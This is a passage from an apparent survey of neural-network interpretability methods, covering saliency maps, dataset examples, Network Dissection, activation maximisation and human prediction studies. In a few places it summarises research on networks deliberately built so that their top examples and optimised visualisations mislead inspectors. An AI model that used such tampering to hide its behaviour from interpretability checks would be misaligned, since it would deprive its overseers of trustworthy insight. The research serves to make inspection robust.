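To avoid this, they combined two small photographs into one image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group of classes. With guided backpropagation, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso. The maps from a random network and from a network that had not learned this task highlighted both objects. Guided backpropagation and the gradient both passed this test.

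This shows that guided pictures can depend on training, which fits the idea of partial image recovery, since trained layers filter out some patches. It doesn't show that the pictures can be used to distinguish two units of the same network. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi compared units within one network, which matters more for visualising a filter.

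Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test is scored. It often uses a similarity measure that depends on whether two maps vary together from pixel to pixel. Two maps of pure noise don't vary together, so a method that outputs noise gets an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

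Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when some layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, randomising the layers above them can't make the grass matter. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were still correlated, so a map that changed completely would exaggerate how much the network had changed.

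They also ran a different kind of test, which blurs the regions of a photograph that each map marks as most important and measures the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient on this test. One likely reason is that the test is about regions of the image, and guided backpropagation marks the edges of prominent objects, where the evidence for a class is often found.

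### What projections are good for

Projections are more reliable for showing where a response comes from than for showing what pattern the filter detects. Zeiler and Fergus checked the locations by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the total activity of the feature map that had responded most strongly. In one example, the projection showed a dog's face, and activity fell sharply when the square covered the face, which is good evidence that the face caused the response. But this doesn't show that the details of the projection are right. Zeiler and Fergus also presented only three photographs.

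The same test showed that one feature map can be a misleading guide to the network's decision. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. According to the 2014 version of the paper, a general shortcoming is that a projection shows one activation and not the joint activity of a layer.

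Saliency maps can also help find objects. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw a box around the main object in each photograph, without training on any boxes. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, their error was 46.4%. This was much higher than the winner's 29.9%, but lower than the 50.0% of their own system from the year before, which did train on boxes.

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how well the three rules could help outline the main object in 4,276 photographs. They gave each map to a program that separates an object from its background by colour, and compared the result with outlines drawn by people. The score is the area the two outlines share, divided by the area they cover together. With AlexNet, the gradient scored 57.1%, guided backpropagation 55.6% and the deconvolutional rule 48.3%. A blob that was the same for every photograph scored 46.3%, so the deconvolutional maps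 added little.

A specialised method that used much more annotation scored 57.3%, only slightly more than the gradient. Many of the photographs showed objects outside AlexNet's classes. The maps can't distinguish well between units, but that doesn't matter for this use because the aim is to find whichever object the network responds to.

Projections can reveal faults in a network's design too. Zeiler and Fergus saw regular artefacts in projections from AlexNet's second layer, which they traced to the first layer's stride of 4. They also found that the first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. When they reduced the filters from 11 pixels to 7 and the stride to 2, the artefacts disappeared.

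The new network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 16.5% of photographs, compared with 18.1% for the copy of AlexNet. It also had denser connections in three later layers, so the changes made in response to the pictures may not account for all of the improvement. Still, projections are suitable for this kind of diagnosis. The artefacts came from the architecture and appeared across many filters, so the diagnosis didn't depend on any one picture representing its filter correctly.

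### Fixing attention in language models

Researchers now use the same idea to trace activations in language models. Instead of switches, they fix the attention weights and normalisation factors that the model computed for one text. Golden's matrices cover the whole path from input to output. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also trace the steps in between.

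They first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, the layers between its attention layers. The substitute consists of features, most of them inactive on any one text, that are easier to interpret than the model's own units. With attention and normalisation fixed, every direct path from one feature to another is linear. The effect of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* is then its activation times a weight that holds for that text:

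$$\text{effect of } s \text{ on } t = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

These effects form an attribution graph, which also contains error terms to make up for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. The trace ends at words and named features instead of the pixels of a projection, so nobody has to judge whether a picture looks right.

Ameisen and colleagues describe several limits of the graph. It takes the attention weights as given, so if a model repeats a name from earlier in a text, the graph can show that the information came from that name, but not why the model attended to it. It leaves the error terms unexplained and omits inactive features, even though it may matter that something suppressed them. The substitute may also compute the same output differently from the original model, so the team tests its interpretations by changing features in the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language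 Model*, a companion paper, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, addressed the missing account of attention later in 2025. Before normalisation, the attention score between two words is a product of two linear functions, one for each word. The score is therefore a sum of contributions from pairs of features, much as a bilinear layer's output is a sum of contributions from pairs of pixels. The largest contributions suggest why the model attended from one word to another.

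## Inspecting a filter's activations across many inputs

A projection or an attribution graph describes only one input. To look beyond a single input, a researcher can run many inputs through the network, record how strongly the unit responds to each, and look for what the inputs that produce the strongest responses have in common. Different inputs have different switch settings, so if a pattern recurs among these inputs, the unit responds to it whichever setting occurs.

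This method needs only inputs and the filter's responses to them, so it works whether the mapping depends on the input because of max-pooling, ReLU gates or attention. But it can only find patterns present in the inputs tried.

### All 32 inputs of a small network

The five-pixel network is small enough to test on every possible black-and-white input. Let white be 1 and black be 0, and put a ReLU after each pool. Each pool then outputs 1 if there is a step from white to black somewhere in its three pixels, and 0 otherwise. The unit adds the two outputs. Of the 32 inputs, six give a response of 2, twenty give 1 and six give 0. These are the top six:

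| Input | Left step, between pixels | Right step, between pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10010 | 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 |
| 01010 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 11010 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 10100 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 10101 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 10110 | 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 |

All six inputs have a bright-to-dark step within pixels 1 to 3 and another within pixels 3 to 5. Anyone can see this from the inputs without knowing the weights or the switches.

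Three of the four switch settings occur in the table. The fourth, which keeps *z*₂ and *z*₃, can't give a response of 2 here because pixel 3 would have to be black for the left step and white for the right one. Input B, [5, 5, 3, 0, 0], had this setting only because its third pixel was grey. So even a complete set of black-and-white images doesn't show everything the unit does.

Averaging the top examples into one picture blurs the steps and hides the rule, because the steps are in different places in different inputs. The mean is about [0.83, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.17], which gives a response of only 1 when used as an input.

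The top six also fit some wrong rules, such as that the unit detects medium brightness, since they all have two or three white pixels. The input 00111 disproves that rule because it has three white pixels and gives 0, but looking only at top examples would miss it. Each of the twenty inputs that give 1 has a step on only one side, so the unit can respond without both steps. The six that give 0 never go from white to black.

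### From a dataset to a grid of examples

Nobody can test a filter on every possible photograph, so the first step is to choose a dataset. A common choice is photographs similar to the training data but not part of it.

The next step is to decide which values to record, since a unit's feature map has many for each image. Keeping the largest value and its position favours images where the pattern appears clearly in one place, while keeping the average favours images that the pattern fills, such as a brick wall. A third option is to keep only the values at one position per image. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) did this for a million ImageNet photographs. It used a random position because values from the centre would over-represent things that usually appear in the middle of a photograph.

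The recorded position also determines how to crop the image. In the 64-filter AlexNet, second-layer units sit 8 pixels apart and have receptive fields of 51 by 51 pixels. If we ignore padding at the edges, the unit in row 3 and column 5, counting from zero, covers a square that starts 24 pixels from the top of the image and 40 pixels from the left. Nothing outside the square can have affected the response, so cropping removes many details that could be mistaken for its cause. Cropping helps less in the highest layers, where a receptive field can cover most of the photograph.

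In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus picked feature maps at random from layers 2 to 5 of their photograph classifier and found the nine strongest activations of each on ImageNet's validation photographs. They displayed these in grids of nine, showing each activation both as a cropped patch and as a projection. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Some layer 4 maps responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some layer 5 maps to whole objects, such as keyboards, in many poses. The nine examples in a grid varied more in the higher layers, and a single picture couldn't have shown this variation.

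The nine patches for one feature map in layer 5 seem to have little in common. But the projections highlight the grass in the background rather than the objects in front, which suggests that the map responds to grass.

Projections partly copy the photograph, so an interpretation like this needs a separate check, which the grey-square test from the previous section could provide. If the map responds to grass, covering the grass should lower its activity much more than covering the foreground. Zeiler and Fergus didn't publish this test for the grass map. In their test on the dog photograph, covering the face also changed the classifier's answer from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball", because a ball was still visible.

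### Naming the pattern with labelled concepts

People who identify a pattern by eye may see what they expect to see. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, consider this a major limitation of visualisation, especially because the people interpreting the pictures usually developed the method.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's judgement with a calculation. They assembled a dataset with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. The procedure for each unit is as follows:

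1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's values exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked area *M* with the labelled area *L* over the whole dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}.$$

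The score, called intersection over union, is the area that is both marked and labelled, divided by the area that is marked, labelled or both. If a unit marks 900 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 600, and 300 are in both, the score is 300/1,200 = 0.25. The unit gets the name of its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

The threshold is low, since two areas of equal size reach it if they share just under 8% of their pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises it and adds that only a small fraction of units pass it, even in the network with the best results. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of named units but not the networks' ranking.

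They also asked people whether each name fitted 15 of the unit's top image patches, using only units that people had been able to interpret in an earlier study. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic names did worse there because the dataset had too few suitable names for simple colours and textures. A unit that responds to something the dataset has no label for will always score badly, even if people can see its pattern clearly.

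Another experiment tested whether it makes sense to name single units. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of a layer with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that a later layer could undo. The rotated layer contained the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. In this network, individual units matched human concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures did.

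### Strong activations and ordinary ones

In their 2012 work on handwritten digits, Zeiler and Fergus argued that a unit's largest activations, which are by definition unusual, show only what it responds to most strongly. They preferred to sample from all of the unit's activations across the dataset, so that the examples reflected its usual responses. The 16 projections they drew for each second-layer filter came from such samples.

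A purely random sample is less useful for a unit that is almost always near zero, because most of the examples will barely activate it. One can instead divide the activations into bands and take a few examples from each.

In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) tested top examples on a unit with a known bias. They trained a network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts, using images in which squares tended to be on the left, and it learned to use position as well as shape. The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares and did not reveal the bias. They then took six images at random from around where the score changes sign, and three of these were other shapes on the left. A large square probably gets a high score wherever it is, so position makes a visible difference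 only in doubtful cases.

Strong activations may also account for little of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each unit of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 photographs. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly they had activated the unit, averaged over its feature map:

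| Photographs included, strongest first | Average share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 photographs matters more than eight times as much as an average one, but together they account for almost none of the effect. One unit in the last group of layers activated most strongly for snow and skiing and less strongly for dog-like animals, so someone who looked only at its top 15 examples would have named it "snow".

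*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which names units with a model trained to match images and text, found a similar mismatch. Its names suited images from the top 0.1% of a unit's activations but were often only slightly related to images from the top 1% and 5%. This doesn't prove that the units have a second trigger. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class out of 50,000, so beagles would fill only the top 0.1% of even a perfect beagle detector's activations. The effect that Oikarinen and Weng measured is stronger evidence because it shows that the network uses the weaker activations.

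Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a unit with a weighted list of up to ten concepts. The list for the snow unit begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. The unit's predicted response to a new image is the sum of each weight times the probability that the image shows that concept. They fitted the weights to the whole range of activations and tested the predictions on images they had set aside. In one test, they replaced the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well the network still worked. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods.

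Top examples can also be made misleading on purpose. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a network can be built so that the natural images that activate a unit most strongly differ from what it normally responds to. Sampling images from the unit's whole range of activations would be a sensible precaution with a network from an untrusted source.

### Labels that change with the dataset

If every image in a collection happened to be black at pixels 4 and 5, only the input 10100 would give the five-pixel unit a response of 2, so the unit would look like a detector for that exact pattern.

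Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a real case of this in BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT's last layer can summarise a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a unit. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated unit 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking something out of a pocket or case. Each set alone would have suggested a clear, simple label.

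The pattern was just as common in other units. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 units, compared with 4 of 29 random sets. Across four datasets, the average unit had 2.5 different patterns. They also found patterns for 27 of 33 random mixtures of units, so a clear pattern in the top examples was no evidence that a unit was special.

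Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences at the extreme of any direction tend to resemble one another. If you walk across a town in any direction, the last ten houses you pass will be neighbours and will probably look alike, but their resemblance doesn't mean the direction has anything to do with their style. In another town, the last ten houses will look different. The four datasets were like separate towns, and a simple classifier could tell them apart from BERT's numbers alone.

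The random mixtures did much worse in Network Dissection. The two experiments define success differently. Ten sentences can share almost any property, while Network Dissection requires a match with a fixed list of concepts over a whole dataset. The architecture may also matter. AlexNet applies a ReLU to each unit separately, which gives individual units a special role, but nothing similar happens to the numbers in BERT's summary.

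A trend that holds in several datasets is better evidence for a label than ten striking sentences from one, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several datasets. They also looked for words that become steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rises. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of units and words they checked, but for the novels and one of the Wikipedia datasets together, it happened for only 7.4%.

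Random mixtures are one control, and an untrained network is another. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon, and the standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. Similarly, several methods for interpreting networks give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues argue that a finding should count only if it beats a clearly stated alternative. For top examples, this means checking whether a random network's units produce equally convincing grids.

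### What a shared pattern proves about cause

If all of a unit's top examples show a dog on grass, the unit might respond to the dog, the grass or both. More photographs of dogs on grass won't show which. It helps to change one thing at a time, for example by covering the grass or finding photographs of dogs indoors.

Even a correct label describes only what activates the unit. It doesn't establish that the network uses the unit to recognise what the label names. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises this as its main objection to Network Dissection. A "lamp" unit, for example, might have no influence on whether the network recognises lamps. One can test this by setting the unit to zero and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising lamps in particular.

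One can also look at what a unit adds to the network's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of a research programme at Anthropic, does this for the hidden units in the MLP layers of language models. Most papers call these units neurons. Each one adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the unit's activation, to the model's internal state, so the input can change only the size and sign of this contribution.

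One unit in the language model Llama 3.1 makes the word "John" more likely both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two triggers look unrelated unless you also consider the unit's effect on the output. An automated description based on when the unit is active didn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap translated the outputs into words with the J-lens, a tool for reading out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages the model's gradients over many positions in text, and that very noisy gradients at some positions can corrupt the average. An average over inputs can therefore mislead here, as it did in the five-pixel network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version first sorts the activations into groups and mostly discards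 the groups that give poor results.

### Whether a unit has one main job

Some units seem to respond to several unrelated things. The standard example, which Anthropic (2023) cites, is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A small grid of top examples may contain only one of the two. With more examples, one can group similar images and name each group.

Such units led many researchers to give up on reading single units and to study learned features instead. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to study InceptionV1 years earlier, thinks that most units with apparently unrelated triggers started with one trigger and then added others connected to it. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect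 "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" to anyone who hasn't seen "diy".

The essay's main evidence for image networks is a retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. With architectural improvements that are now standard, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. Units in smaller versions didn't mix unrelated things either, but they covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind of car. If this holds for other networks, many of the confusing top examples in older studies came from faults in the architecture.

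Cammarata counts a unit's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's units by its most generous measure.

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying on it too heavily. It depends on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included. One unit activates most strongly on text about the Titanic, and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat". The tool that judged them did not detect this because it used only the preceding text.

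Automated descriptions allow a stricter test, because one can use them to predict activations. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 read a unit's five strongest passages, wrote a description and then tried to predict the unit's activations on other passages. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, used AI agents that can run experiments before writing a description. They applied three tests to units of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

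- A model that had only the description judged whether a passage would activate the unit. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the unit's activation word by word. Using these predictions in place of the strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the unit.
- A model wrote new passages to activate the unit, and these produced stronger activations than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text.

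The first test is fairly easy to pass for a unit with a specific trigger. Text that activates a Colorado unit is easy to tell apart from random text, since most text doesn't mention Colorado. Passages about neighbouring states would be a harder comparison. The third test is more convincing, because a description that only fitted the quirks of one dataset probably wouldn't produce record activations in new text. But this test can't reveal a second trigger that the description leaves out.

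Tigges and colleagues also found that most of a unit's influence in Qwen comes from roughly the strongest 3% of its activations at each end. In ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found that the top 2% of photographs accounted for only about 10% of a unit's effect. The networks are very different, and so are the measurements, since Oikarinen and Weng averaged each unit over a whole photograph. Even for Qwen, the result doesn't justify looking at just a handful of top examples, because 3% of a billion tokens is 30 million, and the activations that matter could still vary widely.

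They also found that a model can do without most of its weak activations. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% in the sub-networks that the router had chosen for each token, the loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units 23 open models need when their loss is allowed to rise by the same amount. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining one prediction of a large model could therefore mean reading hundreds of thousands of unit descriptions, even if each one were short and accurate.

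The same post found that the choice of inputs can make units look more selective than they are. In two models with routers, units seemed very selective on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai instead sorted the same tokens with a standard grouping method, the units looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. It had not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router depends less on the token. It had planned a study to test the 90% claim but had not yet tested it. The post also credits researchers at Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of single units can be small and accurate.

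testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts much of the Goodfire work but recalls that interpretability was meant to help anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Ordinary text may contain few examples of such situations, so a unit's description could be accurate for almost everything in a large dataset and still leave out the case that matters.

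Shone and Dunlap looked for units that contribute two unrelated concepts to the output at the same time. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view, but it is a narrower finding than that a unit has one main function, because it covers only what the unit contributes for a single input, not everything that activates it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used units to detect harmful text without further training. They chose the units using the passages that activated them most strongly, automated descriptions and J-lens results. The units generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

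## Natural examples compared with optimised images

Top examples can only show patterns that already occur in a dataset. Activation maximisation avoids this limit by generating an image instead of looking for one. Among all inputs *x* of a fixed length *ρ*, it seeks the one that gives the strongest response *h*(*x*):

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x).$$

For a first-layer filter, we already know the answer: the filter itself, rescaled. A deep unit has no such shortcut, so Erhan and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2009, had a program search for the answer:

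1. Start with random pixels.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the pixels.
3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to length *ρ*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the response hardly rises any more.

### One pattern from each run

The switches and gates may change at every step of the search, and the program then computes the next gradient with the new settings. But each run ends at a single pattern.

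In the five-pixel network without ReLUs, the pattern the search finds depends on where it starts. From input A, [5, 1, 4, 0, 0], the search ends at [0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0], which has length 1 and gives a response of 2. From input B, [5, 5, 3, 0, 0], it ends at [0, 0.71, 0, −0.71, 0], which gives a response of only 1.41. The search stops there because no small change improves the pattern, although better patterns exist. The other two effective filters are also possible end points, each with a response of 2. If the starting pixels are drawn from a bell curve, between 22% and 28% of runs end at each of the four. Someone who ran the search once would see only one pattern and could easily take it for the whole answer.

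Erhan and colleagues expected this problem and tried nine random starts for each unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum responses. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units in its layer, and most patterns activated their own unit most strongly.

Their networks were small, though, and had no pooling. The inputs were 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of photographs. When they enlarged the patches to 20 by 20, the runs no longer agreed. They suspected that the larger patches were too varied for one pattern to represent a unit.

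### Keeping noise out of the image

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that in large photograph classifiers the search usually produces an image full of noise and meaningless fine patterns, to which the unit still responds strongly. They didn't fully understand why, but thought strides and pooling were an important part of the reason, because both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

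The stride in AlexNet's first layer can make the gradient uneven across the image. The layer's filters are 11 pixels wide and sit 4 pixels apart, so three of every four pixels along a row lie under three copies of a filter, while the fourth lies under only two. Pixels under more copies tend to get a larger gradient, which creates a pattern that repeats every four pixels. Max-pooling adds to the unevenness by sending the whole gradient for each block back to one position.

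Researchers therefore restrict the search, a practice called regularisation. One way is to blur the image at each step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can develop. A third is to search only among images that a separate generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it hard to know whether a detail came from the unit or the generative model.

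Methods that worked on older networks failed on deeper ones. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the standard method, applied to a vision transformer, produced images with far more energy in fine detail than real photographs have. Their method, MACO, treats the image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at its average in real photographs and optimises only the waves' positions.

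An optimised image that people can read is usually a compromise, because the unit may respond much more strongly to an unreadable one. In one test, MACO's images gave an average class score of about 5. Without the random crops and added noise, the score rose to 11.7, but the images resembled photographs of the class less closely.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes a set of real images, such as a unit's top examples, and generates an image whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution, rather than maximising the unit's response. This discourages endlessly repeated patterns, which are rare in real photographs. However, the generated image could include anything the top examples happen to share, such as grass in the image for a unit that detects birds' beaks. To prevent this, VITAL weights each earlier activation by how much it contributed to the chosen unit,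 but the method for tracing these contributions can be wrong.

### Several images for one unit

Regularisation makes an image easier to read but doesn't reveal the other patterns that activate a unit. *Feature Visualization* addressed this by optimising several images at once, with a term in the objective that favoured differences between them. This produced several kinds of ball for one unit in InceptionV1, and cats, foxes and cars for another. The term can also introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, merely because they make the images differ.

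In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) explain the need for such a method with an example from the brain. A complex cell in the visual cortex responds to stripes of a certain width and angle, wherever the light and dark bands fall. In a classic model, it does this by pooling the outputs of simple cells that each prefer the bands in a different position.

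If the pooling is slightly uneven, the cell's response peaks at one position of the bands but stays above 80% of its maximum at every other. Cadena and colleagues ran activation maximisation on such a model six times, and four of the runs produced the same image. A researcher who saw only that image would think the position of the bands mattered, and would miss that the cell responds strongly wherever they are.

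Their solution is to optimise a batch of images to maximise

$$\sum_i h(x_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) \;+\; \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

The first term rewards strong responses. The second rewards images that are probable under a generative model of photographs, *P*. The third rewards a large distance *d* between the two most similar images in the batch. Rewarding the average distance instead would not cover all the stripe positions, because half the images could show one position and half the opposite one. The numbers *α* and *λ* weight the last two terms.

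They applied this to VGG-19, a network with max-pooling, and raised *λ* as far as they could while keeping the average response above 90% of the maximum. In one layer, the distance between the most similar images grew between twofold and a hundredfold, depending on the unit. Random starts alone had produced much less variety. Units in a network with random weights were also much less tolerant, so most of the tolerance was learned.

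Some units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid on a lighter background, regardless of its position or angle. Others responded to a shape in a particular place, even when its size and colour changed. In the early layers of ResNet-50, far fewer units responded to a texture regardless of its position. The two networks differ in much more than their pooling, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

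### Asking people to predict a unit's response

An optimised image can look convincing without helping people understand the unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with units in InceptionV1. They showed participants reference images for a feature map, either natural or optimised by the method of *Feature Visualization*, and asked which of two new photographs would activate the map strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

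Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. In both, natural images helped more than optimised ones. In the first experiment, people were also almost four seconds faster with natural images and more confident in their correct answers. Experts did no better than others, and choosing feature maps that looked easy to interpret made no significant difference.

Natural reference images may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how networks treat natural inputs. This is a fair answer if the goal is to predict ordinary behaviour, but the task doesn't test whether optimised images reveal causes, supposedly their main advantage.

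In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. The study involved 323 crowd workers, plus two of the researchers as experts.

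| Task and reference images | No references | Optimised | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs; nine strongest and nine weakest images (10 people) | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, second experiment (23 people) | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Two photographs; only the single strongest image | not tested | about 65% | 73% |
| One photograph with different parts covered; nine strongest images | 60% | about 67% | about 66% |

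Optimised images helped a little in the covering task, but no more than natural ones. Showing both kinds together didn't help further, and neither did blurring everything except the important part of each natural image. Choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63% accuracy, so none of the images added much. The two experts scored only slightly higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the results.

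The result weakens the claim that optimised images show people what causes a response, but the test used squares of 90 by 90 pixels, which are often too large to separate an eye from the face around it. A task with smaller or more precise changes might still favour optimised images.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. Participants scored about 80% with natural images, and did better with them than with optimised images wherever the study compared the two. Optimised images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for the ordinary version, but still not as well as natural images. The study included no optimised images for vision transformers, because no method for making them was generally accepted.

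The task was also easier than most real uses because the two test photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's activations. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated it with photographs from around the 99th percentile, which still activate a unit strongly. Scores fell sharply with natural images and almost to chance with optimised ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that a unit's strongest activations can be a poor guide to its ordinary ones.

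In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a further weakness in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongest reference images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which should have given participants almost no useful information. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could sometimes rule out the wrong photograph because it resembled the weakest reference images, without knowing what the unit responded to. Some of the success in the earlier studies therefore probably came from elimination.

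In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, natural images also outperformed optimised ones when participants saw only strong examples. Elimination using weak examples therefore can't account for the whole advantage of natural images.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks: clicking on the part of a new image that activates a feature, and describing the feature in words. Participants saw natural images, heatmaps and a MACO image together, so the study doesn't show which of these helped. It does show that confidence is a poor measure of understanding, because of the six vision transformers, participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them.

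Fel and colleagues gave 174 people a covering task for the output units of three networks. People did better with images optimised by MACO, a newer method, than with those made by the older method, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no images. The study had no group that saw natural images, so it doesn't overturn the earlier comparisons.

### When an optimised image misleads

Optimised images don't look like photographs, and a network can process the two differently. *Don't trust your eyes* describes networks altered so that optimised images show something unrelated to what a unit normally detects. In one case the images showed the Mona Lisa, and the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, hundreds of units in one layer had almost the same optimised image, and accuracy didn't change.

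The researchers thought such tampering would rarely be plausible, and meant it mainly as a proof of concept. Their test of an unaltered InceptionV1 is more relevant to everyday use. For each class, they compared the activations from its optimised image with those from photographs of the class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the optimised image of, say, a cat was about as similar to cat photographs as photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

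Some difference is expected, because an optimised image is supposed to leave out the sofas and grass that appear with cats in photographs. But if it showed the parts of a cat as the network normally detects them, there should be more similarity in the middle layers. The test covered only output units and one optimisation method, so it doesn't show how large the problem is for hidden filters.

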